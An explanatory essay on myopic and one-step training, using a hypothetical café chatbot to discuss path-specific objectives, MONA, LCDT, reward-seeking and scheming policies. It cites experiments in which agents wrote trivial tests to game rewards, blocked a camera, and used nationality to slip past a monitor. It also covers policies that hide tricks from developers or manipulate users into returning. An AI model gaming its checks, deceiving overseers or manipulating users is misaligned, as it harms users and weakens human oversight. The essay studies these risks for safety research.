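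*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) revises the recommender example to make this explicit. The reward becomes the clicks the user would give after seeing "inert" posts, which leave the user's preferences unchanged. Real users have seen the real posts, so developers cannot observe these clicks directly and would have to infer them under further assumptions.

### Rewarding some effects and ignoring others

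This repair doesn't carry over directly to return visits. A reply can bring a user back only by changing something about the user, so a reward that ignored every such change would be the same for all three replies. The developers would have to decide which changes are legitimate.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a general method for doing this. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their *path-specific objective* rewards the agent for the effects of its action, except those that pass through the delicate part.

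To calculate it, the designers choose a default action and work out what the delicate part would have been like after that action. They then score the agent's real action as if the delicate part had that value. Writing $Z$ for the delicate part, $a$ for the real action and $\bar a$ for the default, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\; Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

In their toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10. When the method treats the person's position as delicate, it scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The method removes the reason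 to push, but it doesn't make the agent prevent falls or help anyone out of the water.

For the café, the developers could treat unsatisfied curiosity as delicate and choose the candid reply as the default. Suppose the cliffhanger would bring back only 50% of users if it left them no more curious than the candid reply does. With accurate forecasts, the candid reply would then score highest, at 0.62, compared with 0.60 for flattery and 0.50 for the cliffhanger.

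The 50% is hard to estimate because the old logs contain few people who got half an answer and weren't curious about the rest. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) explains why this matters, using the example of a mobile game whose AI picks an opponent for a new player. The player loses and then buys whatever weapon the opponent used. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. The designers want the AI to ignore its effect on how highly the player rates each weapon.

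But watching a mace in use also teaches the player how to use one, and in the data, players who learn about maces always come to overrate them too. The AI's model can therefore attribute the purchases to the player's new knowledge, which the designers didn't tell it to ignore, and the AI keeps choosing opponents with maces. A model of the café's users could make the same mistake by attributing return visits to the user's knowledge that the plan has a flaw, and the cliffhanger would then keep its high score.

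Experiments alone can't identify the effects of an action over several steps. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt calculate their objective in simulation, where the designers know how everything works. They also list practical obstacles, such as observing people's beliefs and drawing the right diagram. Deciding which parts of a person count as delicate is an ethical choice that the method leaves to its users.

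### Changing people without an incentive to

Even a perfect repair of this kind removes only the incentive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but doesn't break if you use it as a mallet.

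They tested the method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, using the path-specific objective as the score for population-based training. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty, reasoning that good service may fairly earn it.

The readers' interests then drifted more slowly than with the ordinary score, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed the same readers the same topics more often.

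In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, one of the researchers behind the control incentive agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still affect it while pursuing something else. The research team had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than ordinary side effects. When the variable and the reward are statistically related, an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

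Carey has since defined a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether to earn reward or only as a side effect. Version A has no control incentive over return, but it has an impact incentive, because its best policy writes cliffhangers, which bring people back.

In version A, the developers deliberately created this relationship between reward and return by fitting the forecaster to return visits. Cutting the path to the real user therefore does not protect the user from methods that already worked on earlier users.

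### What removing the incentive still achieves

Defenders of the approach reply that removing the incentive still ends the search for new ways to influence people. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* gives a numerical example. A website suggests five posts in a row, and the user either clicks on the next one or leaves. A post about cats gets a click 50% of the time and a post about pandas only 40%, but anyone who clicks on a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one.

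Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2.0. A recommender that counts its effect on the user's opinions will choose pandas. One that scores each post by the user's original opinions predicts only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it chooses cats. The second recommender could still change someone's opinions by accident, but it doesn't give up clicks now to change those opinions.

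Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument for MONA. They admit they can't prove that one-step optimization rules out any particular class of reward hacking, because the first step of a harmful plan might itself earn a high reward. But they consider it much less dangerous for an agent to stumble on such a plan than to search for one. Plans that look good to the overseer but turn out badly are hard to find in the real world, and the researchers think a myopic agent is very unlikely to find them without explicit planning.

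This defence doesn't fit the cliffhanger well, because version A doesn't find it by accident. In the old logs, people already came back after cliffhangers, so the forecaster rewards the policy for using them. The defence is stronger for tricks that aren't in the logs. Suppose the policy happens to write that it will be lonely until the user returns, which the older chatbot never did, and that this brings 80% of users back within a week. In version B, the line earns 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.87, more than the cliffhanger, and training reinforces it. Version A's forecaster was trained on logs with nothing similar in them. If it scores the line 0.60, training makes the line less likely, however well it would have worked.

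How much protection this gives depends on how well the forecaster generalizes. A simple model fitted only to the old logs may fail to predict the new trick's effect. A forecaster built on a large language model may have learned enough about people to predict that users will return to a chatbot that acts lonely, and version A could then learn the trick without ever trying it on a user. The policy would be searching for ways to influence the forecaster's model of people, which closely matches how real people behave if the forecaster is good.

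MONA relies on an overseer who approves an action only after seeing why it is a good idea, but a forecaster of return visits doesn't check for this. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem for overseers who use a prediction market to judge how well an action will turn out. The traders may notice that an action is the first step of a trick and predict a high reward, without mentioning that nobody would want the trick to succeed. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. Likewise, Version A's forecaster can reward any method of bringing users back that it predicts will work.

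## Checking how the trained policy itself reasons

Two training runs with the same rewards, horizon and causal diagram can produce policies that choose their replies for different reasons. The fourth test is whether the trained policy considers later consequences when it chooses what to write. The training code can't settle this, so the evidence has to come from the policy's behaviour or internals.

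In version A, the three possibilities introduced at the start (raising the forecaster's score, bringing users back, or just following learned habits) fit the forecast rewards equally well. *Two concepts of an episode* describes the same ambiguity in Carlsmith's example of a profit-seeking company, whose model could end up optimizing for the immediate reward instead of the profit.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts the motives that fit training best into three families. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence over the deployed system's behaviour, or something closely tied to it such as reward. *Schemers* want something that this influence would bring them. *Kludges* are mixes of other motives that together happen to fit. A policy that aims at the score is a fitness-seeker, and one that follows habits is a kludge. In the café example, the policy could also be a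 schemer that has some unrelated long-term aim and writes cliffhangers only because developers release policies that score well.

To separate the three aims, an evaluator needs a situation in which each recommends a different reply. Suppose the user adds, "I delete any app that gives me half an answer." Suppose also that the policy has read documents about its own training, according to which the forecaster ignores such remarks and overrates praise. It might then expect the following:

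| Reply | Expected score | Expected chance of return | Which policy writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.60 | 0.70 | The one that aims at return |
| Flattering | 0.80 | 0.50 | The one that aims at the score |
| Cliffhanger | 0.74 | 0.10 | The one that follows its habit |

One such case proves little, because a policy might flatter out of habit or disbelieve the documents. The evaluator would need many cases in which the expected scores and return rates are swapped. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses this kind of choice to define a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task (eating a pizza, in its example) to the completed task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally, so a pattern of choices doesn't reveal the calculation that produced it.

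The policy that aims at return looks 30 days ahead and isn't myopic by this test. The policy that follows habits is myopic, since it considers no consequences. Whether the policy that aims at the score is myopic depends on which scores it pursues.

### This score or every score

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) distinguishes an AI that wants only the reward for its current training episode from one that also wants reward for other episodes, such as those of every copy with the same weights. The second kind is close to a schemer. It has a reason to hide its tricks, because fixing them would reduce its copies' later reward. The first kind has less reason to hide them, because it loses nothing if the developers withdraw it tomorrow.

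A policy might develop the broader aim and treat every copy's reward as its own, because the texts that language models learn from usually refer to an AI as one thing with one name, and developers often train a stable character shared by all conversations.

Training works against this only if episodes affect each other. The post's example is a "confession", a separate episode in which a model has to report honestly how it behaved in an earlier task. A policy that cares about all its copies might conceal a trick so that the developers don't patch it, and would then score worse on the confession. Episodes in Version A don't affect each other, because a frozen forecaster scores each reply to a stored conversation separately. A policy that cares about every score therefore writes exactly the same replies as one that cares only about the current score, so the updates can't favour either.

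Where episodes do interact, the policy might still learn to behave well during training to protect its broader aim. For near-future models that seek reward at all, the post tentatively gives a 55% chance to the narrow aim, 25% to the broad aim with this protective behavior, and 20% to the broad aim without it.

The forecast reward itself may make the policy more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith thinks such goals are more likely when training uses short episodes to try to induce long-term optimization, and version A arguably fits that description better than training on thumbs-up clicks does.

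Hubinger has argued that one-step training could even directly make a policy care about the future. For example, a policy that prefers flattery for its own sake might earn a reward of 0.66. If it came to care about the future, it would have a reason to write cliffhangers during training, so that the updates didn't change its preference for flattery, and it would then earn 0.74. An update that made the policy care about the future would therefore raise its immediate reward. Training could instead remove the preference for flattery, and it isn't clear which change would be easier.

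### How a myopic agent can decline the button

In the button game from the early debate, pressing the button gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent with a discount factor of zero is supposed to press it. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes ways the agent might not press, even though it cares only about its own episode.

The first is *superrationality*, the idea that agents who reason alike can expect to reach the same decision. An agent's reward has two parts: +1 if it presses and −10 if its predecessor pressed. If everyone presses, each agent after the first gets −9, and if nobody does, each gets 0. The agent can't change what its predecessor did, but it can treat its own decision as evidence about it. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the predecessor pressed given that this agent presses, and $p_0$ the probability given that it refrains. The expected rewards are

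$$\text{press: } 1 - 10p_1 \qquad\qquad \text{refrain: } -10p_0$$

Refraining looks better whenever $p_1 - p_0$ is above 0.1. A fairly loose resemblance to the predecessor is enough.

Version C can present a similar choice. Suppose the refitted forecaster gives 0.62 to candour and 0.74 to the cliffhanger, but a month of cliffhangers annoys users so much that every reply scores 0.20 less the next month. A policy that aims only at its current score, and assumes that last month's policy chose as it does, compares 0.62 for constant candour with 0.54 for constant cliffhangers, so it writes the candid reply. Users would be better off, but the same reasoning could lead a policy to cooperate with its trainers now for the benefit of later copies with other plans.

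The updates in version C discourage such reasoning. Within any one month, the cliffhanger still scores 0.12 more than the candid reply, so training keeps reinforcing it. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy-gradient training generally rewards agents for defecting in dilemmas of this kind if they meet similar ones in training. The commenter expects collusion to be more likely if selection acts on whole policies, as in Krueger's population-based training.

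An agent may also refrain from pressing because it doesn't know which step it is in. In a variant of the game, pressing also subtracts 10 from an agent's reward if the agent is past step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. If an agent instead assigns probability $q$ to being past step 1,000, its expected reward from pressing is $1 - 10q$, so it refrains when $q$ is above 10%. The agent doesn't need to assume anything about what other agents will do.

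The post also applies the idea to a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1. Selfish players defect. But if there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their moves, a lone defector averages 0.5, less than the 1 from joint cooperation, so two entirely selfish players can settle on cooperating. Similarly, a policy that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively because, if it is already in deployment, the benefit comes now.

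Someone outside the company could exploit this uncertainty. Mallen of Redwood Research published *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* in February 2026, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that fitness-seeking models might respond to incentives from people who never gain access to the AI project. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* argues that a distant reward can influence a model only if the model cares about reward beyond the current episode, so sufficient myopia may prevent the problem.

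But a policy that cares only about this episode could still respond if it thought the distant party might be scoring it. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026) mentions such a case, in which a forecasting model gives the answers that future AIs would reward. Training might remove this behavior, since it lowers the model's reward whenever the real graders disagree with those answers, but Arun acknowledges that the training pressure could be too weak.

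### A decision theory that is dumb on purpose

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests avoiding these surprises with a "dumb decision theory", a decision rule that ignores clever reasons to cooperate. The obvious candidate is causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks actions only by what they would cause.

| What the dumb agent should do | Does CDT do it? |
|---|---|
| Defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes |
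| Try to cheat on deals with agents it can't contact, and never bind itself in advance | Yes |
| Never reason about being unsure who or where it is | Possibly |
| Refuse counterfactual muggings | Yes |
| Never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, or build one | No |

In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not take a second, open box. The fortune is either there or not by the time you choose, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

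In a *counterfactual mugging*, an agent chooses whether to accept a loss for a benefit in a situation that isn't its own. In the post's version, one button ends the game and gives the agent +1, and the other gives the agent −1 and its predecessor +10. A CDT agent presses the first button. An agent might press the second if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist.

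CDT fails the last requirement because agents that keep such deals often earn more. A CDT agent that foresees many deals would have a causal reason to rewrite itself into an agent that keeps them.

The third requirement is also harder to meet than it sounds. One commenter points out that an agent can be certain about where it is and still be wrong, for instance if it is convinced that it lives in a simulation. Developers would have to give it the specific belief that it doesn't, and the commenter doubts that anyone can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

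The café policy could score perfectly on this list without being short-sighted. The list excludes only cooperation for non-causal reasons. A cliffhanger causes the user to return, so a CDT policy that aims to bring the user back writes one through ordinary causal reasoning.

### LCDT: ignoring one's effect on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes "lonely" causal decision theory, which is meant to exclude ordinary causal planning as well, at least when the plan depends on influencing other agents' decisions. Before choosing, an LCDT agent alters its causal model of the world by cutting the last link in every path from its current decision to any other agent's decision or any of its own later decisions. It then picks the action with the best consequences in the altered model.

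After the cut, the agent still needs some estimate of what the others will do. It uses a fixed prior over its own actions and averages. If $\pi(a)$ is the prior probability of action $a$, and $P(d \mid a)$ is the real probability that another agent decides $d$ after $a$, the altered model uses

$$P_{\text{cut}}(d) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,P(d \mid a)$$

The right-hand side is the same for every action the agent considers, so the agent treats $d$ as beyond its influence. The cuts apply only when the agent chooses an action, so its beliefs about the world can otherwise stay accurate, including the belief that its actions affect people.

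The post tests the idea on a small model of deception. An agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches, or in deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game. Cooperating in training earns nothing but lets the agent move on, perhaps to deployment, where defecting earns 4. An ordinary planner does best by cooperating some of the time. The LCDT agent assumes its actions can't influence the overseer, so it assigns equal value to both actions in training and a higher value to defecting in deployment. It therefore always defects, and developers catch it in training.

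In the café example, LCDT's results depend on what the policy aims at. Assume the policy's prior gives each reply a probability of one third.

If the aim is the user's real return, the reply can affect the return only through the user's decision. The policy cuts that link, so it estimates the same chance of return after every reply, (0.62 + 0.60 + 0.74) / 3, or about 0.65, and is indifferent between them. With a prior of 96% cliffhangers and 2% for each of the others, the estimate would be about 0.73, but still the same for all three.

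If the policy aims for the forecaster's score, and a program computes that score directly from the text, no other agent acts between the reply and the score. In that case the policy cuts nothing, compares the scores 0.60, 0.66 and 0.74, and writes the cliffhanger.

| What the policy aims at | Ordinary causal planner | LCDT planner |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score for this reply | Cliffhanger | Cliffhanger |
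| A thumbs-up from the user | Flattery | Indifferent, expects about 0.62 |
| The user's real return | Cliffhanger | Indifferent, expects about 0.65 |
| Summed scores over two turns, as in version D | Cliffhanger | Cliffhanger, but only for the first score |

The last row again assumes that the second turn's best score depends only on the user's next message. The LCDT policy calculates as if its first reply had no influence on that message, so its estimate of the second score is the same whichever reply it gives, and it makes the same choice under version D's objective as under version A's.

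LCDT is therefore much stricter than a discount factor of zero, since it stops even one-step flattery for a thumbs-up. Yet a policy that obeys it perfectly still writes cliffhangers in version A, because the forecaster has already predicted how users will react, so the policy never needs to model its influence on them.

The indifference is also a serious practical drawback. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that such an agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to change what the person does. The paper suggests using LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems faithfully. A café policy that aimed at return and obeyed LCDT would pick replies arbitrarily, and version A's updates would soon replace it with a policy that scored better.

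### Is the forecaster an agent?

The result for the forecast score depends on the policy's causal model treating the forecaster as software. If the causal model instead labels the forecaster as an agent whose decision is the score, LCDT cuts the link between the reply and the score. Every reply then appears to score about 0.67, so the policy is again indifferent between replies, even though the text, the forecaster and the rewards are unchanged.

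A comment on the post describes the same sensitivity. If a person in the environment hands out the reward, an LCDT agent doesn't respond to it, and every policy looks equally good to the agent. If a sensor or a program supplies the reward, the agent may perform well and will also lose much of its incentive to manipulate bystanders. By this standard, a fixed formula fitted to old logs falls into the second case.

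A forecaster built on a large language model is a less clear case, because it could have aims of its own. Arun imagines a model that forecasts a few weeks ahead extremely well but gives polished, unreliable answers about events three months away. In training, graders could check its short forecasts against what happened, but a reward model judged the long ones immediately, so the forecaster learned to make long forecasts look good. A café developer using such a model to predict 30-day return might be rewarding replies for how well they fit an impressive story about the user.

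Arun's remedy is a chain of short-term forecasts. In August the model predicts what it will predict in September, in September it predicts its October forecast, and only the last forecast is scored against the real event. The model is rewarded soon after each forecast, so even a myopic model has a reason to be accurate. This works only if the model believes the developers will score it this way. Arun also warns that the forecasts become much less reliable if developers train another policy to score well on them, which is how Version A trains its policy.

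LCDT's treatment of people also depends on labels. If the policy's model represents a user as a collection of nerve cells and habits, none of them labelled as an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links and leaves the policy free to manipulate the user. The post acknowledges that all of LCDT's guarantees fail in that case. It suggests, among other things, teaching the policy to label things as people do, because people tend to see agents where there are none, and labelling too many things as agents is the safer error. The comment that contrasts rewards from people with rewards from sensors also points out that learned models may represent people and objects with a single variable, which would first have to be split.

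Even with correct labels, LCDT would allow some long-term plans, because it forbids only influence through other agents. The post gives the example of starting a paperclip factory. Similarly, a chatbot with access to a user's computer could write a script that opens the app every morning. If the developers count any opened session as a return, the script raises the count without relying on anyone's decision, so there is no link to another agent's decision for the policy to cut.

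### Reading foresight from behaviour

Nobody can currently inspect a chatbot's decision theory directly, so most proposed checks rely on behaviour. In a steering test for language models, the evaluator asks the model to choose at random between two options. Each begins with a neutral token, such as "A" or "B", but one continues with an offensive phrase. Some prompts imply that the model will then repeat the chosen option in full, and others don't. If the model avoids the offensive option more often when the prompt implies repetition, this counts as evidence of foresight. Since the letter should be random, the model has apparently made a worse prediction of it to improve the words that follow.

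A careful version also uses pairs in which both options are offensive or neither is, and varies the order and wording. Otherwise a general preference for "A" could look like planning.

Critics object that models produced in different ways can show the same bias, and that hardly anyone would describe these models differently. For example, one model's prompt might introduce an AI that never says anything offensive. The model predicts one token at a time, and it will avoid the letter that leads to the offensive phrase because that letter fits the description badly. A second model could be fine-tuned to imitate the first without the prompt, and a third could be trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty at the end of any offensive conversation. All three would avoid the same letter, so the critics think an evaluator should call all of them myopic or none of them.

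Defenders of the test respond that the cases differ in whether a prompt asked for inoffensive text and whether training scored several tokens together. If a model was trained on whole replies and had no such prompt, they think its bias is more likely to be a sign of foresight. But they are using facts about the training to interpret the behaviour, and the test was meant to reveal what the training doesn't show.

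A second objection is mathematical. A *proper* scoring rule is one that rewards a predictor most, on average, for reporting the true probabilities. The true probability of a two-token passage is

$$P(x_1, x_2) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

so the best prediction of the whole passage uses exactly the same probability for the first token as the best prediction of that token alone. A model that predicts text perfectly can't show any difference between the two aims. The difference can appear in models trained in other ways, such as the café policy.

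In the café example, the steering test would at most reveal planning within a reply. It could show that the policy chooses its opening words to prepare for a hook at the end, but a policy with a horizon of one reply could do that too. Testing whether the policy plans for tomorrow requires changing what it expects of tomorrow, as when the user mentions that the account closes tonight.

Such tests depend on the policy believing what it reads. If the café policy suspects that the account isn't really closing, an unchanged reply doesn't show that it follows a habit. A policy that aims at return might also write the candid reply because it expects an evaluator to approve. Good behaviour is least informative about the policies that aim at the most distant outcomes, which matter most, because they have the most to gain from passing. More broadly, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026),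 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Changing what the policy believes

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, avoids some of this suspicion by changing a model's beliefs before the test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented articles, textbooks and papers that presented certain claims about the models' graders as true. One copy of a model was taught that the grader rewards one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite, and a second copy was taught the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used the first style measures how far the model follows the grader.

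The team applied this to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. The instilled belief had a much larger effect on whether the late checkpoint kept its promise than on whether an early checkpoint did.

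The team checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. In one coding style, the gap was 86 percentage points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tasks, compared with 33 for the original model. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please.

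The café developers could adapt the design. One copy of the policy would learn that the forecaster rewards cliffhangers but users return after full answers, and the other copy would learn the opposite. The measure is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_{1} - \text{rate}_{2}$$

where $\text{rate}_1$ and $\text{rate}_2$ are the shares of cliffhangers that the first and second copies write. A clearly positive gap points to the score as the aim, and a clearly negative one points to real return. A gap near zero would fit learned habits, but it would also fit a policy with both aims in balance or one that didn't absorb the documents.

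Even a large positive gap wouldn't settle whether the policy is myopic, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some other goal. To test for myopia, the café developers would need a second pair of copies with different beliefs about the later effects of today's score. For example, one copy could learn that a slightly lower score today leads the next forecaster to score all its replies more generously, and the other that today's score has no later effect. A policy that cares only about the current score should write the same replies in both cases, unless it reasons superrationally or is unsure which month it is in.

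An alternative that takes fewer resources is to edit the model's written reasoning. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests inserting a sentence in which the model seems to recall what the grader prefers, then letting the model continue. This wouldn't work well for reasoning that the model never writes down.

An evaluator who could inspect the network directly wouldn't have to rely on the policy's beliefs or honesty. Hubinger has suggested that detecting whether a system plans over several steps at all should be easier than finding out how far ahead it plans. The easier check may not be enough for a chatbot, because writing a coherent page already takes some planning across many words. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the planning stops at the end of the reply or extends to the user's next visit.

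## What happened when one-step training was given outcome-based rewards

The four tests classify a system by how it was built and how it reasons, but an evaluator also needs to know what such training does in practice. The closest experiments tested MONA, which combines a one-step horizon with an overseer's judgement of the future. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In one, they also replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting another model finish the task. The agent then learned the kind of cheating that MONA is meant to prevent, although its horizon was still one step.

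### Where the foresight comes from

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. *Single-step* reward hacking needs only one undesired action, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a thumbs-up. *Multi-step* reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, as when an agent blocks a sensor and then exploits the blind spot.

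Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such strategies because it credits early steps with later rewards. MONA puts a single number in place of those later rewards, so for an action $a$ in situation $s_i$ it maximizes only

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects.

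In the post that announced MONA, Farquhar and colleagues call the two sources of long-term behaviour "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". Through optimization, an agent can learn that an early action helps later, even if nobody understands why. From an overseer's approval, it learns only the benefits that the overseer foresaw, so it misses good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. The team's example of such a strategy is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. In 2025 the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and fix reward hacking in them.

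Developers usually tune chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which is already close to MONA. If a developer replaces those ratings with a forecast of whether the user will return, the horizon is still one step and only the source of approval changes.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the first environment, a language model reads a programming problem, writes ten test cases for it, and then writes code that has to pass them. This stands in for work that people can't evaluate without the agent's help. A fixed model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score.

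Suppose the agent can write ten demanding tests or ten trivial ones, all correct, and that its code would pass 70% of the demanding tests and all of the trivial ones. The agent gets a reward of 0.1 for writing either set. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the later reward for the code, which is 0.7 with the demanding tests and 1.0 with the trivial ones, so the totals are 0.8 and 1.1. MONA gives both sets 0.1, so the agent has no reason to make its own job easier.

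Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and told it to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed the reward for the code back to the tests.

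Both agents improved over the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it often wrote code that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on those tests, even though it had also tried the trivial strategy during training.

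MONA didn't reward broad coverage either, so the good result probably came partly from the model's existing tendency to write varied tests. One-step training also left the agent able to hack the reward within a single step, by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues report that it sometimes did. A penalty on long programs made this hack a poor strategy under the final reward.

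### A camera that the agent can block

The second environment, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a box goes into the hole in view of a camera. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get two boxes into the hole and score twice.

In this world the researchers could set the horizon to any length. They used the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops as the approval, and in some runs they added noise to it. An agent with a horizon of one learned the intended behaviour, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. With noisier approval the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

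But a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends in a large loss.

The researchers also trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox, and the methods differed in the same way when averaged over ten runs each. In another test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. MONA can therefore work even after the agent has learned to block the camera.

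The approval in Camera Dropbox is a prediction of future reward, and training on it with a horizon of one was safe. But that prediction assumes a well-behaved policy finishes the episode, and such a policy never scores twice. Version A of the café chatbot lacks this advantage, because half an answer can also bring a user back.

### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

The third environment also has two steps. A language model first summarizes the relevant factors in an invented loan application. It then accepts or rejects the applicant after seeing only its own summary. The decision should not depend on nationality. A monitor, which is a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalizes summaries that mention or hint at nationality.

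The researchers built the data so that using nationality would earn an agent more reward. Deciding by whether the applicant's income exceeds their expenses gives the rewarded answer 70% of the time, while deciding by nationality gives it every time. A rewarded decision earns 1 and any other earns −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Across five seeds, the ordinary agents came close to a perfect score, while the MONA agents reached about 0.4. The monitor's penalties for both groups were below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the rewarded answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores barely changed. The ordinary agents' decisions therefore depended on nationality, although the monitor had found almost nothing to penalize.

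The penalty doesn't seem to have caused this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results were much the same. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The team designed these environments to make multi-step reward hacking easy to see, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. The team also built an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but ended up bidding to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The team suspects a problem with the training setup and calls the result inconclusive.

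### Letting a frozen model finish the episode

In the main loan experiment, the only reward for a summary came from the monitor and didn't depend on whether the later decision was right. In the experiment closest to forecast rewards, training still had a horizon of one, but a frozen model used the agent's summary to make the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

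A good argument for using a frozen model is that it doesn't adapt, so the agent can't coordinate with its future self. In ordinary training, the agent can adapt its summaries and decisions to each other, because training changes both.

The agent quickly learned to exploit the frozen model instead. Its summaries led that model to decide by nationality, even though the model was never told the applicants' nationalities. Changing the nationality on the applications again showed that the decisions depended on it. One-step training avoided this when the approval came from a language model that rated the summary without seeing a decision.

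Farquhar and colleagues present the result as a graph and don't say how many seeds they used. The result also comes from a single artificial task, designed so that the data reward the wrong behaviour. The experiment shows that outcome-based approval can defeat one-step training, but not how often it would.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why a horizon of one didn't help. Let $p$ be the chance that the frozen model accepts the applicant after reading a summary. If accepting is the rewarded answer, the average approval is

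$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

A neutral summary with $p = 0.6$ earns 0.2, and a summary that raises $p$ to 0.9 earns 0.8. If rejecting is the rewarded answer, a summary that lowers $p$ to 0.1 also earns 0.8. The agent reads the nationality before it writes, so it can tell which answer earns the reward. Training only has to reinforce summaries that move the frozen model's $p$ toward that answer.

More generally, let $\mu$ be the frozen policy that finishes the episode, $r_j$ the reward at step $j$, and $T$ the last step. Averaged over many completions, and without discounting, the agent's one-step reward is

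$$r^I(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} r_j\Big] = Q^{\mu}(s_i,a)$$

This is the value function of the frozen policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the value under the agent's current policy, so the two methods differ only in which policy completes the episode.

An accurate forecaster in version A would give the policy nearly the same kind of number, with the older chatbot in the place of $\mu$. The comparison is an inference from the two designs, since the loan experiment used no forecaster:

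| | Loan experiment | Version A |
|---|---|---|
| What training reinforces | A summary | A reply |
| Who acts afterwards | A frozen decision model | The user, and the older chatbot |
| What counts as success | Agreeing with data that favour using nationality | The user returning within 30 days |
| How the result reaches the reward | The frozen model completes the episode | The forecaster predicts the result from past episodes |

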